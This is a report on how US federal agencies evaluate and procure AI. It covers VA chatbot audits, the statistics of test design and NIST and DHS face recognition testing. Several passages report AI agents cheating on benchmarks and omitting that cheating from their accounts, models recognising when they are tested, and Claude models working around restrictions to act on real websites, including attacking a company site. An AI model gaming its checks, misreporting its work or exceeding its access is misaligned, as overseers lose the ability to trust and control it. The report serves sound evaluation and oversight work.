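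The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. GAO reviewed 13 purchases at Homeland Security, the VA and other departments and found that agencies were not doing this systematically, which limits their ability to improve their testing, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. In a separate review of privacy, GAO asked experts about the challenges of using AI and selected ten. OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of them, HSToday's *GAO* reports.

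### An audit of chatbots in veterans' health care

The most detailed public check on how an agency applied the rules is *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. It covers VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, both general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patients' information.

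The inspectors examined an internal app where staff shared prompts, the written instructions they give a chatbot. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes and 17 for summarising records or other patient information. The VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the chatbots for such work, but one online forum about VA GPT had almost 11,000 active users over 90 days.

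The VA had not classed either chatbot as high-impact, but it had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool in trials that listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the note. The Scribe therefore had to undergo pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment and monitoring. Most of the clinical prompts were for similar work, which the chatbots did without any of these safeguards. VA leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible for checking the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

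VA OIG cited a study of AI-written clinical notes to show what could go wrong. The study found invented statements at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of them were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. That is roughly seven serious inventions and six serious omissions per thousand sentences. The study did not test the VA's chatbots, whose error rates could be higher or lower. The VA did not centrally evaluate its staff's prompts or the text the chatbots produced.

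The VA also could not rely on finding the errors afterwards. The inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched its patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the system had no category for AI, the VA could not tell which notes a chatbot had drafted, and a safety manager might record the harm to a patient without knowing that AI was involved.

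A VA official said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fits M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles as well as control risks. The inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They judged that this use was not high-impact because they checked the output against the originals and did not base decisions on it.

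The inspector general could recommend changes but could not order the VA to withdraw the chatbots. The VA agreed to consider whether the Scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chatbots, and promised guidance that would include performance checks before clinical use. The VA's target date is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline.

Other agencies could easily have the same problem. An OMB official said, in remarks reported by FedScoop, that more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An agency can classify a tool when it buys it, but employees will keep finding new uses for a general-purpose chatbot.

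### A failed attempt to put the rules into law

OMB can rewrite its memos at any time, but the PREPARED for AI Act would have made similar duties permanent. Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate's homeland security committee approved it 8 to 3 that July. The bill lapsed in January 2025, along with H.R. 9043.

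In *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs described a bill that would have required agencies to test high-risk AI systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. One of the committee's reasons for the bill was the case of an Afghan refugee who was wrongly denied asylum after an AI tool mistranslated Pashto. The bill would also have required vendors to provide documents on their evaluation methods and their systems' known limitations, and contracts to cover testing.

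The bill would also have required GAO to report every year on whether agencies were classifying their AI correctly. An outside auditor might have noticed sooner that the VA treated two similar kinds of note-writing differently. But the bill allowed waivers and let each agency's chief AI officer judge whether a vendor's documents were good enough. It also recommended "procurement innovation labs" to try out new ways of buying technology, not to test AI.

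### USAi, the shared platform

USAi, a website that the General Services Administration (GSA) opened in August 2025, is the nearest thing civilian agencies have to a common testing facility. Federal employees can use it to try chatbots, generate code and summarise documents with models from different companies. At the launch, GSA described it as an "evaluation suite" on which agencies could measure each system's performance and find its strengths and limitations before deciding what to buy. Dashboards show agencies how their staff use the models. GSA offers USAi free to every federal agency, but neither its launch announcement nor its announcement of a later agreement with CAISI includes the number of agencies that use it.

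Usage figures can show that employees like a model and return to it, but not whether its summaries are accurate. GSA signed the agreement with NIST's CAISSI in March 2026 to improve evaluation. According to GSA, CAISSI will provide software and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on tests in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), whose title uses the centre's earlier name, adds that the partners will produce tools for measuring how systems perform after deployment.

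It is unclear how demanding the tests will be. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation methods, its scoring or whether it would publish the results. At about the same time, GSA proposed a contract clause giving the government the right to evaluate vendors' AI for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". This right would help any agency whose vendor resists testing.

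USAi could do some of the work of a separate laboratory, such as the privacy and security checks that agencies would otherwise repeat. Small agencies would gain the most. Eleven of them reported a total of only 60 AI uses in 2025, according to Brookings, and few could justify their own testing team.

But many high-impact systems are not general chatbots. The VA's list includes software that detects unusual behaviour on its networks, and trying out language models on USAi would not help test that software. Even with a chatbot, testing the bare model would miss any instructions, filters or links to the agency's records that the vendor has added. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems for which Brookings had information about the developer.

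CAISI's guidelines could help the Social Security Administration build a test for disability claims, but the administration would still have to supply the claims and the caseworkers to check the answers. Sharing test results is also risky, because one office may use a model for a very different purpose from the one another office tested it for. Bowman raised this concern about Homeland Security's plans to share AI models.

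The agreement does not give GSA or CAISI the power to stop an agency from using a model that tests badly. The agency makes that decision, and it may have spent a year planning the service. Even an excellent test on USAi might have changed little at the VA, because officials had already decided that the chatbots did not need the safeguards for high-impact AI.

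## What a laboratory test can establish, and who sets the pass mark

An agency that tests an AI system has to work out what the test can prove. Suppose an agency handles a million benefit claims a year, and a system reads each claim and advises a caseworker to pay it, refuse it or ask for more evidence. To test the system, a laboratory draws a random sample of old claims, has experienced caseworkers settle the right advice for each, and counts how often the system gets it wrong.

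The count matters because a language model comes with no other assurance. Dobriban (2025) points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that these models generate text by sampling from a probability model, which by default does not guarantee correctness, safety or fairness.

### How many claims to check

Even if the system gets every claim in the sample right, its error rate may not be zero, because the sample may have missed the claims it gets wrong. Let p be the true error rate. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)^n. The laboratory finds the value of p that makes this chance 5% by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, the laboratory would see no errors less than 5% of the time.

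If a vendor's system handles 100 claims in a demonstration without a mistake, its error rate could still be 3%, or 30,000 wrong answers a year on a million claims. To show a rate below 0.1%, the laboratory needs about 3,000 claims handled without a mistake, and a 0.1% rate would still mean 1,000 errors a year. If caseworkers need half an hour to settle the right advice on each claim, preparing the sample takes them 1,500 hours.

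Requiring a perfect score can also fail a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, would still make at least one mistake in 3,000 claims about a quarter of the time. The laboratory could allow one mistake, but then the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the sample has to grow to about 4,700 claims. The laboratory must fix the sample size and the number of mistakes allowed before it starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding claims until the result looks good.

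Checking for unfairness between groups also takes a lot of claims. Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of claims from one group and 12% from another. Two samples would differ a little by chance even if the system treated both groups equally well, so the samples must be large enough to tell a real gap from an accidental one. The standard formula for the number of claims in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

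The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction. The 0.84 gives the laboratory an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). The second bracket measures how much results vary from claim to claim. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more claims to detect. To tell 10% from 11%, the laboratory would need about 14,700 claims per group.

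If the second group files only 5% of all claims, a simple random sample would need about 76,000 claims to include 3,800 from that group. The laboratory would do better to draw 3,800 from each group. Even then, the test would miss a two-point gap one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that the system treats the groups equally.

### Which claims the score describes

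AI 800-3, NIST's guidance on the statistics of evaluation, distinguishes two meanings of a score. NIST's *New Report* explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

An agency nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all similar claims, because it already knows the answers to last year's claims. This figure is less certain than accuracy on the test itself, since the test claims may be easier or harder than usual. If the system gets 300 of 3,000 claims wrong, its measured error rate is 10%, but its rate on all similar claims could plausibly be from 8.9% to 11.1%. NIST applied its methods to 22 models on three benchmarks, and it notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions.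 An agency that picks a vendor for a one-point lead may therefore be relying on a difference due to chance.

NIST's statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next if it was a logic question. If the claims system consistently gets certain kinds of claim wrong, the agency can identify them and send them to a person, but if it is inconsistent, two people with identical claims could get different advice.

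Caseworkers may be poor judges of where a system will make errors. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. A laboratory that concentrated on claims people find hard could miss mistakes on easy ones.

### When test claims differ from real ones

Old claims are complete files that somebody has already put in order, while new ones arrive with missing pages and blurred photographs, and the claimant may have misunderstood the form. Statistical formulas cannot correct for this difference, because they are valid only if the sample comes from the same population as the claims the system will handle.

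In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They conclude that most tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real use, so agencies also need to measure systems after deployment. This is also hard, because the correct answer often becomes known late or never. For example, if a claimant is wrongly refused and does not appeal, there is no record of the mistake.

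The claims system only gives advice, so its effect also depends on what caseworkers do with it. A laboratory could measure that effect with an uplift study in which half the caseworkers have the system. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological problems of such trials.

One of these problems has already spoiled a major trial. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger trial that August with newer tools, but more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the data unreliable and thought the refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it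 was. A benefits agency could have the same trouble once its staff depend on the system, so it should run the trial before then.

### Claims the model has already seen

If a fifth of the test claims were in the model's training data and the system gets all of those right, a true error rate of 10% shows up as 8%. The effect is harder to see when the system gets a perfect score. If it makes no errors on 3,000 claims but half of them were in the training data, only 1,500 are evidence about new claims, and the upper bound on the true error rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

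NIST lists, among the unsolved problems of AI measurement, how to determine how much a model's training data overlaps with the test data. The safest defence is sequestered data, which here means claims that no developer has ever held.

Keeping the test data secret is not enough if the model can find the answer during the test. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that evaluators found they had accidentally left the solution to a hacking puzzle in a file the models could open. A test on benefit claims would have the same flaw if the laboratory left the original decision letter in the claimant's folder.

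### Tests that make a model look weaker than it is

A laboratory also needs to know whether someone could misuse the claims system, for example by prompting it to reveal another person's records. A low success rate for attacks is a good result, but a tester who makes little effort can easily get one. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries it once will probably report that the system is safe, but someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

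Badly written rules can also make a test misleading. NIST used to tell models in one cybersecurity test that they could not look up "any additional information" about the flaw they had to exploit. Human researchers would normally download and inspect the software, so the rule could have hidden what a model can do in practice. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new wording, which allows models to inspect the software but not to look up analyses of the flaw.

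### Cheating and test awareness

NIST wrote those rules after it searched its old records for cases in which a model had solved a task in a way that defeated the task's purpose. The search covered agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. Agents can often run code or browse the internet, so they have many unintended ways to reach a high score. NIST gives the share of records in which a model succeeded by cheating.

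| Benchmark | Intended task | What the model did instead | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking puzzle | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in software | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in software | Passed the checks without a proper repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (NIST's version) | Attack a server through a given flaw | Produced the required effect by another route | 4.8% |

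These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed some cases. A laboratory trying to show an error rate below 0.1% cannot ignore cheating at 0.3%. The averages also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of the 498 SWE-bench tasks without a proper repair, and NIST found no such case among the other four models it checked. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models whose Cybench logs NIST examined for guessing had tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded.

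In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all tried to cheat in hacking tests, according to the news site CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. A laboratory therefore has to check what a model did rather than rely on the model's account.

NIST uses other language models to search the logs and has people check what those models flag. It recommends extra scoring checks hidden from the tested model, and clear rules with automatic failure for breaking them. NIST learned only from other evaluators' published logs that they had run SWE-bench without internet access, while it had run the benchmark with access, so their scores were not strictly comparable.

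A claims system could exploit a bad scoring rule even without internet access. If the automatic marker gives credit for naming the right regulation, advice that names every regulation will score well but be useless to a caseworker.

Some models can also detect that they are being tested, as Rao and colleagues note, and may behave differently in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with emissions tests. To check for it, the laboratory could give the system one set of claims that are obviously tests and another that look like everyday work, then compare the error rates. It would need about 3,800 claims in each set to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. The everyday set also has to be convincing, and more capable models may be better at recognizing it as a test.

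### Updates after the test

If the vendor updates the model every month and the laboratory repeats the full test each time, the laboratory has to check the system's advice on 36,000 claims a year. It can reuse some claims, but results on them are less trustworthy once the vendor has seen them. Retesting on 300 claims takes much less work, but even a perfect result only rules out error rates above 1%. US regulators partly address this problem for medical devices by approving some planned updates in advance.

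An update can also make old evidence of safety obsolete. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in 2025, AI models gave novices no significant help with a sequence of virology tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports on an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. By 2026 newer models gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 trial was no longer good evidence that models could not help novices.

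The claims system can get worse even if the vendor changes nothing. Congress may change the eligibility rules, or a factory closure may bring in a kind of claim that was rare in the sample. Rao and colleagues list detecting this "drift" among the main difficulties of monitoring.

### How to choose a pass mark

One way to choose a pass mark is to start from the number of errors the agency can tolerate each year. If it handles a million claims a year and can tolerate 1,000 errors, the maximum error rate is 0.1%. Another way is to require the system to do at least as well as the caseworkers. The laboratory then has to test the caseworkers on the same claims, and their error rate may embarrass the agency.

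Neither method settles how to weigh different kinds of error. Suppose the vendor offers two settings. The strict setting wrongly recommends refusing 6,000 eligible people a year and paying 4,000 ineligible ones. The generous setting wrongly recommends refusing 2,000 and paying 10,000. The strict setting makes fewer mistakes, 10,000 against 12,000, so a pass mark based on total errors favours it. But it recommends refusing three times as many eligible people. The laboratory can supply all four numbers, but it has no special authority to decide how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong refusal. That is partly a political judgement, and people with the same data will disagree about it.

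Someone must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the pass mark is an error rate below 1%, and the system makes 24 mistakes in 3,000 claims. Its measured error rate is 0.8%, but the plausible range for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.2%. The system therefore fails if the vendor has to prove that it meets the mark, but passes if the agency has to prove that it doesn't. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, requires a laboratory that declares a product compliant to apply a "decision rule", which says how it allowed for uncertainty, but leaves others to decide how strict the rule should be.

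People also disagree about what to test. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined 17 other civil society organisations in asking NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement of its draft guidance on benchmarks, and to support benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. A pass mark can cover differences in how a system performs for different groups of people only if the laboratory measures those differences.

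Under OMB's current rules, each agency sets its own pass mark, and the officials who set it may also want the service to open on time. They could see a score of 96% and then set the requirement at 95%. The agency could prevent this by publishing the pass mark, the decision rule and the weights for different errors before the test begins. Congress or a regulator could set the limits for the most serious decisions. But a single limit for all benefits would be crude, because a mistake about emergency food aid does harm much faster than one about a small tax credit.

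### What guidance and standards settle

NIST's guidance helps laboratories measure AI systems, but others must set the pass mark. A laboratory can use AI 800-3 to state which kind of accuracy it is estimating and how uncertain the estimate is, but the document does not specify how accurate an agency's benefits system should be. AI 800-4 mostly lists unsolved problems. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", or limits on how far performance may fall before somebody must act, and Rao and colleagues list their absence as a gap.

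Much of the rest is still in draft. NIST opened its guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, for comment in early 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST published a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026. Comments are open until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A laboratory that wants to run a trial with caseworkers therefore has no final NIST guidance on uplift to follow.

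NIST generally helps organisations design their own tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents another draft, AI 200-2, on the grounds that requirements vary widely between uses. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a benefits agency, whose rules no general test will cover, but two agencies can both follow the method and set very different standards for similar systems. NIST also keeps an online collection of measurement tools, but a listing there does not mean that NIST has validated the tool or judged it suitable.

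International standards do not fill the gap either. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its responsibilities, risk assessments and records. A vendor can hold a certificate under it and still sell a claims system with a 10% error rate, because the certificate covers the vendor's management, not the product's accuracy. Rao and colleagues cite a review that found that the ISO standards it assessed also differ from the EU's AI Act on what counts as an AI system.

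A 2026 NIST report lists test methods and metrics among the subjects that most urgently need standards. It also proposes a way to judge whether AI standards achieve their aims. Existing standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. For now, an agency that wanted to certify the claims system would have to write most of the requirement itself.

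### Securing the laboratory

Testing can harm people outside the laboratory if, for example, the claims system can send letters or change records, because a mistake could then affect a real claimant. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

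A mistake in a test's set-up can cause an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were running without the cyber safeguards of released products, which is normal in a test before release. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, so a government laboratory that hired a contractor would need to check the contractor's set-up as carefully as its own.

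These cases also complicate the problem of test awareness. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual, but if it is mistaken, it may attack a real target that it believes is part of the exercise.

Anthropic has since built an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard test environment to reach outside systems, although models had used several configuration errors within it.

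In October 2026, NIST, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Under these practices, a laboratory should give an agent only the access its task requires, use computers that it can discard after one test, and route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved sites. It should expect agents to find and exploit security errors frequently. It should also rehearse its response, notify the government of incidents, and check that its containment works before it resumes testing.

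For the claims system, the laboratory could remove names from the old claims, cut the connection to the agency's live records and supply imitation email and payment systems. This isolation makes the test less like real use. NIST accepts that for coding tests, which it now runs entirely offline, but in cyber tests it still lets models install software and visit approved sites because some legitimate work requires it. The claims system may need to look up a current regulation or an employer's address, so the laboratory would have to provide copies, which a capable model might notice.

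## Federal tests that measure AI but do not approve it

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than twenty years without approving or rejecting any product. Its programme provides the fullest public record of a government laboratory measuring AI, publishing the scores and leaving the decisions to others. The programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until NIST split it in two, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. The half that covers identifying people is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

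### How NIST tests face recognition

Developers anywhere in the world can submit face recognition software to NIST for free. NIST tests it on photographs withheld from developers, many of which come from government files, including police mugshots, visa applications and pictures taken at border crossings. It runs the software as a "black box", so companies can keep their methods secret, and then publishes each algorithm's error rates under the developer's name. Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists who run the tests, states in the talk *Face Recognition* that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement.

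The software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the software reports a match. A false match links two different people, and a miss fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. NIST reports both error rates and sets no pass mark.

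Small error rates add up when a system searches a database. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and the database holds N people, the chance that a stranger wrongly matches somebody in it is:

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f, when N × f is small

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that makes one false match per million comparisons. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would set off about five false alarms. With a database of 12 million people, a size NIST uses in its mugshot tests, the same threshold would give a false match in almost every search. The operator would have to raise the threshold and accept more missed matches. With some search algorithms, however, the number of false matches hardly grows with the database.

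### The 2019 study of demographic gaps

The programme's best-known result came from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The study compared the error rates of 189 algorithms from 99 developers by sex, age, and race or country of birth, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In US mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

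The gaps varied by algorithm. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one possible cause of the gaps is that a developer's training images under-represent a group.

Earlier academic studies often missed differences in false match rates between groups because they adjusted the threshold to give every group the same rate, then compared miss rates. Grother and colleagues used one threshold for everybody because most real systems do. They advised system owners to know their particular algorithm and also to measure its accuracy on their own images.

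### Recent results

NIST now reports demographic gaps in a table that it last updated in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 gives a false match overall. It then lists the best and worst rates among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between those two rates.

Most of the algorithms submitted since 2019 have such gaps, according to Grother's June 2026 talk. In one example, about 1 in 16 searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the database wrongly returned another East Asian woman. For Eastern European men, the figure was about 1 in 1,300.

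Who is in an agency's database also influences whom the errors affect. Grother imagines a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons within the first group and one per 10 million within the second. If the agency searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, it gets about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. Adding more people from the first group would widen the difference, even with the same software.

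Accuracy has improved greatly. When Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. A very accurate algorithm can now rank well below the best. In a 2026 update, a new algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of genuine matches between border photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million. It ranked 112th in that category, in a programme with more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

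In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest search benchmark. Its claims, listed in ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), include first place in every mugshot test and over 40% fewer identification errors on visa photographs than the company's 2025 entry.

Ageing still causes errors in even good algorithms, especially when the first photograph shows a teenager. A Clearview AI algorithm from 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose database photograph was taken in their early teens, ten years before the search.

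### What publication changed

Developers now compete on NIST's rankings, including the demographic ones. Idemia advertised one algorithm as more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. It is hard to tell how much the rankings improved the products, because developers switched to neural networks over the same period.

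Buyers also use the scores. TECH5, which sells fingerprint systems, said its customers refer to NIST's fingerprint tests when choosing systems for passports and elections, according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. NIST notes that it tests only the algorithms, not the whole systems those customers buy. A joint report from the Justice and Homeland Security departments, published by DOJ, lists "using only algorithms that meet high accuracy in testing" among the departments' safeguards. NIST sets no pass mark, but an agency with such a policy has set its own.

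Virginia wrote NIST's test into law. Senate Bill 741 (2022) allows police to use only facial recognition algorithms that have achieved at least 98% true positives on relevant images in a NIST test, with "minimal" variation between demographic groups. The 98% minimum limits missed matches but not false ones, so an algorithm could meet it with a low match threshold that wrongly matches many innocent people to suspects. A sound legal standard would have to limit both errors at the same threshold.

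Publishing NIST's demographic study did not prevent misuse of face recognition. In 2023, four years after the study, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years because the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches. The commission acted only after customers had been harmed.

Police searches are a harder problem because the score matters less. Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the suspect is not in the database. Avoiding a mistake then depends on the person who reviews the list. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. NIST's 2019 study excluded the human reviewers, so it did not measure how often officers pick the wrong face.

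Software also becomes outdated, so an agency can buy the top-ranked product and be running a mediocre one a few years later. Grother warns that agencies may keep using old algorithms, and recommends contracts that let them upgrade.

### The Maryland Test Facility

NIST's tests use existing photographs, so they cannot show whether an airport's camera takes good ones. After a 2021 study of face recognition at boarding, Grother called cameras "an influential variable" and advised officials to run further tests on their own equipment, according to NIST.

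The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does this kind of testing at its Maryland Test Facility, the nearest thing to a civilian agency's own AI laboratory. The department's science directorate and Customs and Border Protection launched the facility to test biometric systems for people entering and leaving the country, Biometric Update reported. A contractor, SAIC, manages it. Because DHS buys such systems itself, the facility is a second-party tester.

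The facility specialises in scenario tests, in which volunteers use a complete system in a staged version of its intended setting. The testers collect new images under controlled conditions and record details about each volunteer. According to slides published by NIST (2022), scenario tests can answer demographic questions that tests on real operations cannot. For example, an airport does not normally know each passenger's skin tone, so it could not calculate error rates by skin tone from its own records.

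The main events are "rallies" for technology companies. At the first, in 2018, 364 volunteers passed through a mock security checkpoint and completed 4,368 system assessments, according to Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*. Biometric Update's *Hundreds of participants test high-throughput systems for DHS biometrics rally* (2019) reports that the next year's rally used more than 400 paid volunteers. The department measured the systems' speed and accuracy, and whether people liked using them.

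The 2020 rally tested whether facial recognition could identify travellers without requiring them to remove their pandemic masks. It took ten days and involved 582 volunteers from 60 countries, six image-capture systems and 13 matching algorithms, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-MdTF event focuses on facial recognition of mask-wearing pandemic travelers*. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that the median system identified about 77% of masked volunteers and the best identified 96%.

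Unlike NIST, DHS set a minimum standard for this rally. A system had to capture and correctly match at least 95% of people, but one that fell short could still be sold. Among volunteers without masks, 32 of the 60 systems met the standard for white people but only 22 met it for Black people, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021).

The 2022 rally helped to explain such gaps. It tested four camera systems with ten algorithms, 40 combinations in all, on 575 volunteers. Only 17 combinations met the department's threshold for correct identification, Defense Daily reported. Some cameras had difficulty exposing darker skin and, to a lesser extent, very light skin, according to MeriTalk. Defense Daily's *Latest Tech Rally Shows Improvements In Face Recognition Systems* reports that the lead testing official observed after an earlier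 rally that algorithms were improving while cameras needed more work. An agency that relied on NIST's rankings alone could therefore buy an excellent algorithm and pair it with a camera that makes it fail for some passengers.

The cost of running the facility does not appear to be public. Its method is labour-intensive because each rally needs several hundred people to attend in person. A laboratory for benefits chatbots would need a similar number of volunteers to find out how claimants use the chatbot, though it would not need a mock checkpoint.

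There is little evidence that the facility influences purchases. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reports that DHS withheld the vendors' names in 2022 and used aliases in the 2019 results. Anonymity may persuade more companies to enter, but it prevents other agencies from looking up which system did best. The rallies may have had more influence on what vendors build. One requirement in 2022 was to avoid photographing bystanders, and Arun Vemury, who directed the department's biometric centre, concluded that "if you specify it, industry can come up with solutions".

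IDSL, the group that staffs the facility, also advises other governments. It recommended to Maryland's legislature that the state test face recognition on images and databases like those it intends to use, and choose the vendor by the results. It also advised checking that the version the state buys is the version it tested, because vendors update their algorithms frequently. This is useful advice for buying almost any AI system, but a state has to pay for the tests and find people to run them.

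### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began to apply the method of its face recognition tests to other kinds of AI, through the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run on that data. AITE is separate from NIST's centre for testing frontier models.

The first three tasks use images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size of each test, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of one unnamed example model, where lower scores are better.

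| Task | Test items | Measure | Score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny trap for electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Judge whether software has correctly identified the genetic variants in part of a genome | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Judge from three video frames whether a public safety event is happening | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

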